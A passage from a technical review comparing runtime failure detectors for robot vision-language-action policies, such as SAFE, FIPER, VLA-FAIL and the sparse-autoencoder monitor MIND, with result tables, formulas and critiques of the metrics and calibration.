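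The table gives F1 scores averaged over permitted false-alarm rates from 10 to 90%.

| Policy and setting | Always raise an alarm | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.527 | 0.713 | 0.753 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.831 | 0.859 | 0.873 |
| π0, physical arm | 0.732 | 0.409 | 0.541 |
| π0-FAST, physical arm | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.805 |

SAFECAST outperformed SAFE in every test, but with π0 on the physical arm, both had lower F1 scores than an alarm that is always on. At a permitted false-alarm rate of 10%, SAFE scored 0.17 and SAFECAST 0.30. F1 favours constant alarms when failures are common, but scores this low still mean that the detectors missed many failures.

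Rajaprakash and colleagues also report ROC-AUC, and SAFECAST's lead on this measure was statistically significant in three of the four settings. Their ROC-AUC covers only the part of the curve that their thresholds reach, so values such as 0.38 do not mean worse than chance, and comparing them with SAFE's original AUROCs would be misleading.

Pooling further changes, such as lighting and table texture, generally gave worse results than pooling distractors and rewordings alone. The method also does not restore the conformal guarantee, because a deployed robot will meet changes that are not in the calibration data.

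### Predicting a failure and its type

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) aim to raise an alarm before the mistake happens. Their detector, VLA-TuG, is a recurrent network that takes activations from the part of the VLA that processes images and text. They used the language model Gemini to mark when the mistake became apparent in each failed rollout. They train VLA-TuG on the steps up to that point and discard the rest, arguing that later steps only teach it what a failed attempt looks like.

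This is nearly the reverse of Hide-and-Seek's reasoning. VLA-TuG labels all the steps before onset as failures, which Park and colleagues regard as mislabelling. Podolinsky and colleagues tried three other labelling schemes, including SAFE's, and each reduced early detection on their largest benchmark, LIBERO-X. They did not test Hide-and-Seek, so the disagreement is unresolved.

Their measure counts a failure as caught only if the alarm comes by its marked onset. The score is the average share of failures caught across false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, so a detector that raised alarms at random on the first step would score 20. The table covers tasks outside the training data. ActProbe, described below, uses the policy's actions rather than its activations.

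| Test | VLA-TuG | SAFE-LSTM | SAFE-MLP | Mahalanobis | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 with π0.5 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 | 40.2 | 26.7 |
| LIBERO-10 with GR00T | 47.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 | 30.6 | 22.7 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 | 22.3 | 13.9 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Physical arm with GR00T | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 | 19.6 | not tested |

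The test on new skills, which removes a whole behaviour such as pushing buttons from training, is the best available check on unfamiliar failures. SAFE-LSTM dropped from 62.5 on familiar skills to 30.1 on new ones. VLA-TuG dropped from 67.8 to 39.0, and Mahalanobis distance from 71.2 to below the random-alarm score. On the physical arm, the best detector was less than six points above random alarms. (All the activation-based detectors used VLA-TuG's input here, so SAFE did not have the final-layer features that it was designed for.)

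Podolinsky and colleagues also calibrate differently, to limit missed failures as well as false alarms. Their procedure tests each candidate threshold on successful and failed calibration rollouts. It accepts a threshold only if the data support, with 90% confidence, both a false-alarm rate of at most α and an early-detection rate of at least β. If no threshold passes, it returns none.

For most targets, the procedure returned no threshold on 4 to 7 of 14 LIBERO-X splits. When it returned one, both targets always held on familiar tasks, and the false-alarm target held on new tasks in 40 to 86% of splits. A standard conformal threshold met the false-alarm target in 57 to 71% of splits on familiar tasks and at most 21% on new ones. Part of this gap arises because conformal calibration bounds the false-alarm rate on average over possible calibration sets, so the rate for an individual set will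 often exceed the bound, and because the new procedure's figures exclude the splits where it returned no threshold.

With both rates bounded, a designer can work out how often an alarm will be right. If a share p of rollouts fail, at least this share of alarms are correct:

pβ / [pβ + (1 − p)α]

On LIBERO-X, 58% of rollouts failed, so with β = 0.5 and α = 0.25, at least 73% of alarms would be correct. For a robot that fails in 5% of rollouts, the guaranteed minimum would be only about 10% with the same β and α.

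VLA-TuG also predicts which of ten types of failure occurred, such as a missed grasp or a wrong object. On new simulated tasks, its balanced accuracy was up to 79% higher than that of always guessing the most common type. Always guessing one type gives a balanced accuracy of 10% when all ten types occur, so a 79% improvement would raise it to only about 18%. On new physical tasks, the improvement was 8%. Podolinsky and colleagues show examples in which an alarm paused the robot and a correction led to success, but they did not measure how often this works. The RESCUE study examines whether acting on a SAFE-style alarm is worthwhile.

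### What hidden states add to actions

A policy computes its actions from its hidden states, so those states should contain at least as much information about a coming failure. They also contain thousands of numbers that have nothing to do with it, and a detector trained on a few hundred rollouts may do better with less. *ActProbe* tests this with two numbers per planning step. One is the average squared difference between the new action chunk and the previous chunk where they overlap in time. If the old plan moved the gripper 2 centimetres left at some step and the new plan moves it 1 centimetre right, that step contributes 9. The other is the overall size of the chunk:

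√(‖a₁‖² + ‖a₂‖² + … + ‖a_H‖²)

A small recurrent network combines these with the time elapsed, as a share of the step limit, and an embedding of the instruction.

The ActProbe paper scored detectors on the first quarter of each rollout. On held-out tasks, ActProbe's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.76 in four settings, nine percentage points above SAFE-MLP on average. The two were closer on training tasks, and SAFE-MLP scored higher on OpenVLA, at 0.81 against 0.76. This fits the explanation that hidden-state detectors learn details of the training tasks.

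However, when successful rollouts end early, this measure gives an advantage to any score that tends to rise with time. A quarter of a failed 500-step rollout is 125 steps, while a quarter of a success that ends after 250 steps is about 62. ActProbe can benefit because elapsed time is one of its inputs, and SAFE-MLP benefits because its score is a running total, so the effect on the comparison is uncertain.

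Podolinsky and colleagues found the opposite ranking. On new LIBERO-X tasks, ActProbe scored between 14 and 23, around or below the level of random alarms, while SAFE-LSTM scored between 30 and 41. This may be partly because the robot acted on the wrong object in 37% of the LIBERO-X failures. A smooth, confident reach for the wrong cup can produce the same actions as a reach for the right one, and ActProbe receives the instruction but no information about the scene. Hidden states can encode both the instruction and the scene. But wrong-object failures cannot be the whole explanation, because ActProbe also trailed with π0.5 on LIBERO-10, where there were none.

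ActProbe depends heavily on the instruction. On simulated coffee-making tasks, replacing the instruction with one from an unrelated category cut its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.40. ActProbe and SAFE-MLP were also tested in 24 trials on a physical humanoid, after being trained in simulation on a different robot. ActProbe classified 11 attempts correctly and SAFE-MLP 5, compared with an average of 12 for random guessing.

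## FIPER and VLA-FAIL: novelty scores that need no examples of failure

SAFE has to learn from failed attempts and may miss kinds of failure that were not among them. Other detectors learn only from successful attempts or from the policy's own training data. They measure how unusual the policy's features or actions are, so they might react to a failure that nobody has seen before. But they also tend to raise alarms in unfamiliar situations that the policy can handle, and their designers have tried several ways to prevent this.

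### FAIL-Detect

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, compared nine such scores in a framework called FAIL-Detect. Their own score, logpZO, was the most consistent. It takes the policy's observation embedding, which combines encoded camera images with the robot's state. A separate flow-matching network learns to shift embeddings from successful attempts, in small steps, until they look like draws from Gaussian noise. At runtime, the network shifts a new embedding in the same way, and the score is the squared length of the result z:

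s = ‖z‖²

If z has 64 components, a familiar embedding should score about 64, with a standard deviation of about 11. A score of 110 would be about four standard deviations above the mean. But training doesn't determine where the network maps an unfamiliar embedding, so it could land near the centre and get a low score.

Xu and colleagues used conformal thresholds that vary over the rollout, as SAFE does. When they picked the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 0.76 in simulation and 0.74 on a two-armed robot. These figures overstate the accuracy a designer could expect, because the designer has to pick a score in advance. On two simulated tasks, logpZO took at most 0.04 seconds per step. STAC, which checks successive action plans (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, 2024), took 1.45 seconds because it samples 256 action chunks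 at every step.

The robot tests also showed that most of these scores often flag harmless novelty. The robot had learned to clean up a spill with white and grey towels, and the experimenters gave it a green one. In a folding task, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula next to it. The robot usually failed under these conditions but sometimes succeeded. With thresholds calibrated on familiar successes, most scores raised many false alarms, and some flagged almost every successful run.

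Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jittery and perhaps should count as failures. Calibrating on successes from the changed setting reduced the problem, but designers can only do this for changes they already know about. Raising the camera by 10 centimetres in simulation did not cause the same problem.

### FIPER's observation score

FIPER, the system from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tries to separate harmless novelty from danger by raising an alarm only when the observations are unusual and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

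The observation score uses random network distillation, a technique first developed to make reinforcement-learning agents explore. It needs two networks that both take the policy's observation embedding e as input. The target network g has random weights that never change. The predictor f learns to reproduce g's output on embeddings from successful rollouts. The score is the distance between their outputs:

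s(e) = ‖f(e) − g(e)‖

The target computes an arbitrary function, which the predictor can learn only from examples. Suppose the embedding were a single number that always lay between 0 and 1 in successful rollouts. The predictor would match the target closely in that range, but at 3 it would have to extrapolate and would probably be wrong. FIPER uses a six-layer predictor and a four-layer target so that the predictor has enough capacity to keep its error small on familiar embeddings.

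FIPER trains the predictor on 50 successful rollouts in simulation and 10 on a physical robot, then uses the same rollouts to set the threshold. This reduces the data needed, but the conformal guarantee no longer holds. The predictor's errors are likely to be smaller on these rollouts than on new ones, which would make the threshold too low.

### The entropy of sampled actions

For the action score, FIPER samples between 30 and 256 action chunks from the policy at each planning step. It divides the space around the gripper into cells and counts how many samples fall in each. If a share p_c of the samples falls in cell c, the entropy in bits is

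E = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c

FIPER computes this for every future step in the chunk and adds up the results.

Entropy works better than variance when a policy has two clear options, which is common. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and half of its 32 sampled plans go left and half go right. The variance is large, but the samples occupy only two cells, so the entropy is 1 bit. If the policy had no clear option and its samples were spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, the entropy would be 3 bits, even though the variance might be smaller.

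Both scores are sums over a short window of recent planning steps. FIPER also tested a running total over the whole rollout, which raised alarms much later. The total worked best on tasks where failed rollouts lasted much longer than successful ones, so FIPER concludes that the total detected failures mainly by their length. Scoring each step alone flagged most successful rollouts.

### Requiring both signals

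A policy may cope with an unusual observation, and its actions may briefly be uncertain in a successful rollout because human demonstrators did the task in different ways, so either score alone can raise a false alarm. Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds should remove many of these false alarms. It also preserves any guarantee on the false-alarm rate, because the combined detector raises an alarm only when the action score does.

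*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* reports tests on three simulated tasks and two physical ones. The table compares the two ways of combining the scores under three kinds of threshold. Detection time is a share of the maximum episode length and covers only the failures the detector caught.

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
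| Both scores | Separate for each step | 92% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Both scores | Conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both scores | Conformal constant | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Either score | Separate for each step | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |
| Either score | Conformal band | 98% | 82% | 0.08 |
| Either score | Conformal constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |

FIPER's main results use the first row, where the threshold treats each step separately and so has no guarantee for the whole rollout. The conformal versions have lower false-alarm rates but miss more failures and detect them later. Their false-alarm rates of 13% and 16% are still well above the permitted rate, which averaged 5.5%. Unlike the calibration rollouts, most of the test rollouts came from unfamiliar conditions.

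The developers chose the first row using a measure they call timestep-wise accuracy. It resembles balanced accuracy, but a detected failure counts as 1 minus its detection time instead of 1. FIPER scored 0.65. A detector that raised an alarm at the first step of every rollout would score 0.5, so the measure penalizes early false alarms only lightly.

FIPER's average balanced accuracy was 0.78, compared with 0.69 for logpZO and 0.68 for STAC. Using both signals instead of the action score alone raised the average only on the physical tasks. In simulation, with 300 to 800 test rollouts per task, FIPER and the action score alone both averaged 0.70. On the physical robots, FIPER averaged 0.91 and the action score 0.81, but these tasks had only 20 test rollouts each. In one of them, where a robot pushes a chair under a table, only about seven rollouts failed, so missing one more failure would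 lower that task's balanced accuracy by about seven percentage points.

The chair task also shows why a small detection time can be misleading. FIPER's average of 0.27 is a fraction of the 22-step planning limit, so the alarm came at about step 6, when an average attempt lasted only 8 steps. The EgoOddball study re-analyses FIPER's data to find out how much of FIPER's performance can be explained by elapsed time.

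The other physical task was folding a rope into a pretzel shape. In some rollouts, the experimenters twisted the rope about its own axis, which changed how it bent. The twist becomes visible only after the robot has laid down one end and the rope springs back, so a novelty check on the first camera image would miss it.

FIPER's tests used policies trained for single tasks. Some of FIPER's developers have since built a vision-language-action model that stops and waits for help when it is unsure, according to Informationsdienst Wissenschaft's *“Self-reflective” robot recognizes its limitations* (2026). They then train the model on those situations, which they say reduces the training needed by up to 20%. The announcement doesn't include a false-alarm rate or detection time.

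### VLA-FAIL's feature distance

Sampling dozens of action chunks at every step is too slow for most large robot models. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) introduces two scores that need only the chunk the policy will use anyway. The first is a Mahalanobis distance in the last layer, computed after removing a source of variation unrelated to the scene.

Because flow-matching models such as π0.5 refine random noise into actions, their features depend on the noise and the pass as well as the observation o, and the same image gives different features each time. VLA-FAIL always computes the features on the first pass, with the same noise sample a*:

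f*(o) = f(o, pass 0, a*)

The fixed sample has to be used on the first pass, because the input to that pass is pure noise whatever the robot is looking at. On later passes, the half-refined actions depend on the scene, so a sample that was normal for one scene would be unusual for another.

The last layer outputs one feature vector, or token, for each of the H actions in the chunk. VLA-FAIL runs through the data used to fine-tune the policy once, to find a mean μₛ and a covariance Σₛ for each token position s. The score is the largest squared distance of any token:

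D(o) = maxₛ [f*(o)ₛ − μₛ]ᵀ (Σₛ + λI)⁻¹ [f*(o)ₛ − μₛ]

The small constant λ keeps the covariance matrix invertible. Separate statistics for each position help because the policy may use different features to plan the next movement than one much further ahead. When Seligmann and colleagues pooled all positions, the average area under the precision-recall curve for the robot model X-VLA fell from 0.91 to 0.74 on six physical tasks. This area summarises how precise the alarms remain as the threshold falls to catch more failures, and 1 is perfect.

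They also tried logpZO and random network distillation on the same fixed-noise features. The three scores performed almost equally well, averaging 0.90 to 0.92 with X-VLA and 0.72 to 0.76 with π0.5. Changing the features made a larger difference than changing the score. With random noise and features from all passes, random network distillation fell from 0.73 to 0.49 on π0.5. Noise in the features may therefore be partly why distance scores did only moderately well on π0 in earlier work.

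### Disagreement between successive plans

VLA-FAIL's second score compares each new action chunk with the unused part of the previous one. If the policy plans H actions and carries out R of them, the remaining H − R overlap with the start of the next plan. STAC compares the whole distribution of possible plans, whereas VLA-FAIL compares only the two plans that the policy actually produced:

cₜ = (1/D) Σ_d (1/v_d) · (1/(H − R)) Σᵢ |a_old(R + i, d) − a_new(i, d)|

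D is 3, for the three directions of movement, and v_d is the distance that the new plan covers in direction d during the overlap. Dividing by v_d makes the same disagreement count for more in fine movements. A disagreement of 1 centimetre counts as 0.1 if the plan covers 10 centimetres, but as 0.5 if it covers 2. A lower limit on v_d keeps sensor noise from producing huge scores when the robot is almost still.

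A policy sometimes changes its plan for good reasons, so the detector smooths the score:

sₜ = 0.9 sₜ₋₁ + 0.1 cₜ

After a sudden and lasting rise in disagreement, the smoothed score takes seven planning steps to move halfway to its new level. Smoothing therefore delays detection, and the feature distance doesn't need it.

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score reaches its threshold, whereas FIPER requires both. In the tests by Seligmann and colleagues, plan disagreement did well when the robot made fast, jerky movements. The feature distance tended to catch more failures in which the robot retried the same action endlessly or fell back on default movements that did not fit the scene. A detector that required both scores would miss many failures of either kind. But two scores that each raise false alarms 5% of the time can raise them up to 10% of the time when either one is enough to trigger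 an alarm.

The system adds little computation. On an Nvidia RTX 5090, the time to produce an action chunk rose from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA (2.2%) and from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5 (1.3%). Preparing the feature statistics took about an hour for one task and requires access to the fine-tuning data.

### Combining precision with detection time

The area under the precision-recall curve gives a late alarm as much credit as an early one. Average detection time alone is no better, since a detector that always raises an alarm at the first step has a perfect detection time. Seligmann and colleagues therefore combine detection time with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. They scale each rollout's length to 1 and record the time of the first alarm in each failed rollout, or 1 if there was none. For each threshold k, they average these times to get Tₖ and also compute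 the precision Pₖ. They discard any threshold that another one beats on both counts, and add up the rest in order of precision:

area = Σₖ (Pₖ − Pₖ₋₁) Tₖ

Suppose half of all rollouts fail. Raising an alarm at the first step of every rollout gives a precision of 0.5 and an average time of 0. A higher threshold gives a precision of 0.8 and an average time of 0.4, and the highest threshold gives a precision of 1 and an average time of 0.7. The area is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.26. A lower area is better.

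The metric doesn't require anyone to mark when a failure began. But it has the same limitation as FIPER's detection time, since an alarm after 40% of the rollout may come before or after the mistake. The area is also summed starting from the failure rate, so it can be at most 1 minus that rate. If a policy fails in 80% of rollouts, the area cannot exceed 0.2, however bad the detector is. The metric is therefore fair for comparing detectors on the same rollouts, but not for comparing tasks or policies.

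### Results with π0.5 and X-VLA

The physical tasks included stacking, long kitchen and drawer routines, and following a language instruction, with about 80 rollouts per policy and task. The simulated tests used LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances to the LIBERO tasks. In the table, the first figure is the area under the precision-recall curve (higher is better) and the second is the detection-time area (lower is better). The physical figures are averages over the six tasks.

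| Setting | FIPER's action entropy | STAC | Plan disagreement | Feature distance | VLA-FAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical, X-VLA | 0.91 / 0.22 | 0.48 / 0.45 | 0.95 / 0.22 | 0.91 / 0.20 | 0.94 / 0.19 |
| Physical, π0.5 | 0.67 / 0.40 | 0.78 / 0.37 | 0.83 / 0.31 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.77 / 0.31 |
| LIBERO-Plus, X-VLA | 0.82 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.31 | 0.96 / 0.27 | 0.87 / 0.20 | 0.94 / 0.18 |
| LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 | 0.73 / 0.43 | 0.45 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.46 | 0.64 / 0.52 | 0.72 / 0.47 |

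With X-VLA, the feature distance was less accurate than plan disagreement but had a better detection-time area, so it must have raised alarms earlier. With π0.5, it was worse on both measures. Seligmann and colleagues argue that only the combination is reliable across tasks. But for π0.5 on the physical robot, plan disagreement alone was more accurate on average than the combination and equally good on timing.

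STAC's performance depended heavily on the policy. On LIBERO-Plus, it was almost perfect for X-VLA but the worst detector for π0.5.

The feature distance's precision-recall areas on LIBERO-Plus, 0.87 for X-VLA and 0.64 for π0.5, exaggerate how much better the detector works on X-VLA. A detector that guesses at random has an area equal to the failure rate. The published precision and recall figures imply that X-VLA failed in roughly a third of the rollouts and π0.5 in about a sixth, so random guessing would score much lower on π0.5.

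Seligmann and colleagues also tested RAPT, the monitor that predicts a robot's body readings without using the policy's features. On four of the physical tasks, RAPT's area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.85 with X-VLA, compared with about 0.97 for VLA-FAIL, and 0.76 with π0.5, compared with about 0.79. RAPT is at a disadvantage in manipulation because body readings contain no information about where the objects are.

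### False alarms at a fixed threshold

These areas summarize performance across every possible threshold, but a deployed robot needs a single threshold. For the physical tasks, Seligmann and colleagues calibrated each score on 20 successful rollouts, allowing a 5% false-alarm rate. The conformal rule then sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, so one success with an unusually high score can raise the threshold and make the detector miss many failures.

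| Task | X-VLA: failures caught | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: failures caught | π0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 52% | 0% | 82% | 14% |
| Drawer | 96% | 7% | 69% | 33% |
| Cups | 96% | 8% | – | – |
| Kitchen | 100% | 14% | 89% | 12% |
| Stack T | 89% | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| Mixer | 92% | 17% | 33% | 0% |

(The published π0.5 results for the cups task repeat X-VLA's digit for digit, which looks like a copying error, so the table omits them.)

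Some of these rates are based on very few rollouts. X-VLA failed so often on Stack T that only one or two successes seem to have remained for the test. Its 17% on the mixer task corresponds to one false alarm in six successes. The 33% for π0.5 on the drawer task has better support, because most of those rollouts were successes. A robot that stopped in a third of its good attempts would be of little use unless stopping caused almost no disruption.

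The LIBERO-Plus figures are steadier because they come from many more rollouts. Judging by the published accuracies, VLA-FAIL raised false alarms in 6 to 14% of successes, depending on the policy and the group of tasks, and caught 74 to 99% of failures. Its average false-alarm rate was about 9% for X-VLA and 10% for π0.5, close to the sum of the two scores' separate rates. On the long tasks, the feature distance caught every X-VLA failure with a precision of 97%, which is hard to reconcile with its area of 0.86 under the precision-recall curve unless each task had its own threshold.

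### Harmless novelty

FIPER's either-score rule raised false alarms in at least 57% of successes, far more than VLA-FAIL did with the same kind of rule. The two methods differ in their calibration as well as their scores. FIPER's calibration rollouts came from familiar conditions, while most of its test rollouts had altered objects or positions. For its physical tasks, VLA-FAIL took the calibration rollouts at random from the same pool as the test rollouts. Its false-alarm rates on those tasks therefore apply to a robot that keeps meeting the conditions it was calibrated for, and do not show what would happen with an unfamiliar object, such as a green towel.

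A direct test would change only the appearance of a scene, confirm that the policy still succeeds, and count the alarms. Mahato and Ren (2026) came close to this in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. They altered the images that OpenVLA received in five simulated tasks but left the simulator's state, physics and instructions unchanged. They ran 100 episodes in each condition, using the same starting positions. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%, while a colour shift caused no failures.

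The colour-shift result is suspicious, although it looks like an ideal case of harmless novelty. OpenVLA failed in 43 of the 100 episodes with unaltered images, so if the result is correct, the shift made it much better at the tasks. An error in the recording seems more likely. The published warning counts also include only unaltered and partly covered images, so they do not show whether the colour shift set off the monitor.

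Unlike FIPER and VLA-FAIL, the monitor was trained on examples of failure. It is a logistic regression on the activations of one middle layer, trained to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure. In failed episodes with the black rectangle, it separated steps shortly before the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. That figure is optimistic because the training and test episodes shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. When the image was shifted sideways instead, the AUROC was 0.689.

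Despite the high AUROC, the monitor gave 3.32 warnings per episode on clean images, largely because Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the level that 5% of steps in clean episodes exceed. The warning figures imply episodes of about 380 steps, so about 19 steps per episode would be above the threshold even if nothing was wrong. Some of the warnings may have been correct, if these runs failed as often as the other clean ones. Calibrating on whole episodes would prevent most of the false alarms, but the monitor would miss more failures.

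As policies improve, they succeed in more novel situations, so a novelty detector raises more false alarms. In FIPER's simulated tasks, the altered conditions led to failure in 43, 64 and 71% of rollouts, so a detector that flagged every altered scene would have been right about that often. On LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 failed in only about a sixth of the rollouts, so about five in six of the same detector's alarms would have been false.

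### Confident failure

The reverse problem is a policy that fails in a familiar-looking scene without its actions becoming uncertain. FIPER raises an alarm only when actions are uncertain, so it will miss this kind of failure, and would do so even if the observations were strange. VLA-FAIL can catch it if the features are unusual. But Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because both the features and the plans may look normal.

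Agia and colleagues expected this gap when they introduced STAC, so they added a slower monitor for attempts that make no progress. It gives a vision-language model a video of the attempt, a description of the task and the time limit, and asks whether the robot is failing. Together, the two monitors caught over 97% of failures by their diffusion policies, 18% more than either one alone. The vision-language model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is fast enough for a stalled robot but too slow to stop one from putting the wrong cup in the microwave.

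## MIND: changes over time in named internal features

A robot that closes its gripper just short of a bowl may move smoothly and stick to its plan, so comparing successive plans can miss the mistake. A SAFE-style probe might catch it, but an engineer can't tell from its single score what went wrong. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* introduces MIND, a monitor that splits the policy's activations into separate features, names some of them (for example, "gripper closing next"), and tracks how they switch on and off during a rollout.

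### Sparse autoencoders

Single activations are hard to interpret because a network usually represents more quantities than a layer has numbers, so each number helps to represent several of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these quantities again. It turns an activation vector x into a longer list of feature values α, almost all of them zero, and rebuilds x from that list:

α(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

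x̂ = c + Σᵢ αᵢ(x) uᵢ

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and uᵢ is the direction in activation space that belongs to feature i. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to minimize the rebuilding error plus a penalty on active features:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ αᵢ(x)

Suppose a layer has two numbers but represents three quantities, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second quantity is present, at strength 2, the activations are (−1, 1.74), so both numbers are far from zero. The three directions sum to zero, so strengths of 1, 3 and 1 would give the same activations, but the penalty would be 5λ instead of 2λ. The penalty therefore favours the description that uses only the second quantity.

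For OpenVLA, MIND expands the 4,096 activations of a middle layer into 16,384 features, about 50 of which are active at a time. On one group of tasks, the activations rebuilt from these features miss about a fifth of the variance in the original activations.

Small errors in reconstructing a policy's activations can make it fail. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, replaced a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction while the robot was acting. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 68% to almost zero at three of the four layers tested, although the reconstructions captured at least 91% of the variance. At the fourth layer, the success rate was 35%. Another robot model, π0.5, still succeeded in at least 95% of attempts. Jin and colleagues suggest that small errors push OpenVLA's output from one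 discrete action to another. MIND only reads the activations, so it does not harm the policy, but its features may leave out details that OpenVLA needs for control.

### How a feature earns a name

MIND's developers choose the possible names before they look at any activations. Some names describe a state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe a decision, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels every simulated frame with the concepts that are true at that moment.

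A feature can take a concept's name if the concept is true in at least 90% of the frames where the feature fires (precision) and the feature fires in at least 5% of the frames where the concept is true (recall). The feature must also fire at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the feature takes the name of the one with the highest recall.

Suppose the gripper is about to close in 1,000 frames. A feature that fires in 74 of those frames and in 6 others has a precision of 0.925 and a recall of 0.074, so it qualifies for the name. When it fires, the gripper is very probably about to close. But it misses 926 of the 1,000 frames, so when it does not fire, that is only weak evidence that the gripper will stay open. Several features can share a name and together cover more frames, though the rule does not require this.

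The name must then pass the same test on held-out episodes, with firings in at least five episodes. For OpenVLA, these episodes include new starting positions and, in each group of tasks, one task that MIND has never used. At the new starting positions, 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features in each group kept their names. The same rule gave no lasting names to single neurons, random directions or the features of an untrained copy of OpenVLA.

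### Clamping a feature

A named feature fires when its concept is true, but the policy might not use the feature. To test whether it does, the developers clamp the feature, meaning they hold it at 1.5 times its highest recorded value at every step while the robot acts.

On OpenVLA, clamping worked for twelve of fourteen movement concepts. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, and in most cases the arm was 5 to 22 centimetres from its unclamped path after 20 steps. Clamping other features or pushing in a random direction never raised the share by more than eight percentage points.

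On π0.5, clamping a feature moved the arm in the direction opposite to the feature's name. Clamping the feature named for movement along +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, while clamping random features gave 48%. Directions fitted to labelled actions also moved the arm the wrong way, so the naming rule does not explain the reversal. A feature can evidently predict a movement without causing it. The prediction is enough for an alarm, but suppressing the feature to correct the robot could make the error worse.

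The developers clamped only decision features, and only in simulation. They did not test whether the policy acts on a state feature such as "gripper near bowl".

### General or memorised features

An earlier study, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on how widely such features apply. It classified features as general if they fire at similar events across many episodes, such as whenever the robot grasps something, and as memorised if they are tied to a particular episode or scene. By its count, 97% of π0.5's features were memorised in the version fine-tuned on LIBERO, and 89% in the version fine-tuned on DROID, a much more varied collection of real-robot data. For OpenVLA, the share was 99.6%.

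A memorised feature will probably stay off in a new scene even when the robot is doing well. A monitor that treats this inactivity as a sign of failure will raise false alarms in scenes that are new but harmless.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* attributes the high share of memorised features to Swann and colleagues' method. They averaged the activations of all tokens in a frame, which mixes image patches with words, and people named the features by inspecting episodes. MIND analyses each token separately and names features by a fixed rule.

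For OpenVLA, however, the two results are compatible. Even at the top of both ranges, MIND has 59 lasting names among 16,384 features, or about 0.4%, and Swann and colleagues classified the same share as general. The true share could be higher because MIND's count leaves out general features whose meaning is not on its list.

The gap is real for π0.5 in simulation. MIND's monitor used names for about 20% of the features in the part of the network that generates actions and 8% in the part that processes images and text. But MIND's test for π0.5 is also easier to pass. It used four tasks with rearranged objects, and a feature that fires only when the robot grasps a bowl in one of those tasks could be named "bowl grasped". Swann and colleagues would probably count that feature as memorised, because it doesn't fire in the other tasks.

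Swann and colleagues think they undercounted general features. One feature fired at the robot's home position in 73% of episodes, but their classifier labelled it memorised because it fired only once per episode. They had trained the classifier on only 30 hand-labelled features per dataset. When they tried analysing tokens separately, they found fewer than ten general features per layer. This did not test MIND's method, because they still merged all the patches of each camera image.

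In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) provide some evidence that averaging loses information. π0.5 succeeded in 81% of attempts when they rebuilt its activations token by token, but in only 3% when they averaged the action tokens first. Of two other robot models, SmolVLA did equally well either way and X-VLA did better with averaging. They averaged action tokens rather than the image and text tokens that Swann and colleagues used.

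The count also changes with the classifier. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) added three statistics to the four that Swann and colleagues used, and classified 64% of π0.5's visual features and 44% of its action features as memorised. The finding that more varied training data produce more general features seems more reliable than any of the percentages.

Activations can also encode a memorised movement. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations on one task and inserted them while the robot faced another. The robot then followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of cases. In a test with a physical arm, they moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres. When they inserted activations recorded before the move, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. Without them, it went to the new position, so the policy was not replaying a movement by default.

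### Five numbers for each feature

At every step, MIND records five numbers for each named feature. The first is 1 if the feature is on and 0 if it is off. Three running averages give the share of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was on. The fifth number, the switching rate, is the average of |bₜ − bₜ₋₁| over 16 frames, where bₜ is the on/off value at step t.

Features with the same average can have different switching rates. A feature that stays off for eight frames and then on for eight has a 16-frame average of 0.5 and a switching rate of 1/16, or about 0.06. If it alternated at every frame, the average would still be 0.5 but the switching rate would be 1. In one failed attempt, the feature for "arm going down next" flickered like this while the arm hovered above the table.

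MIND puts all the numbers into one vector z and computes a linear score:

s = w · z + w₀

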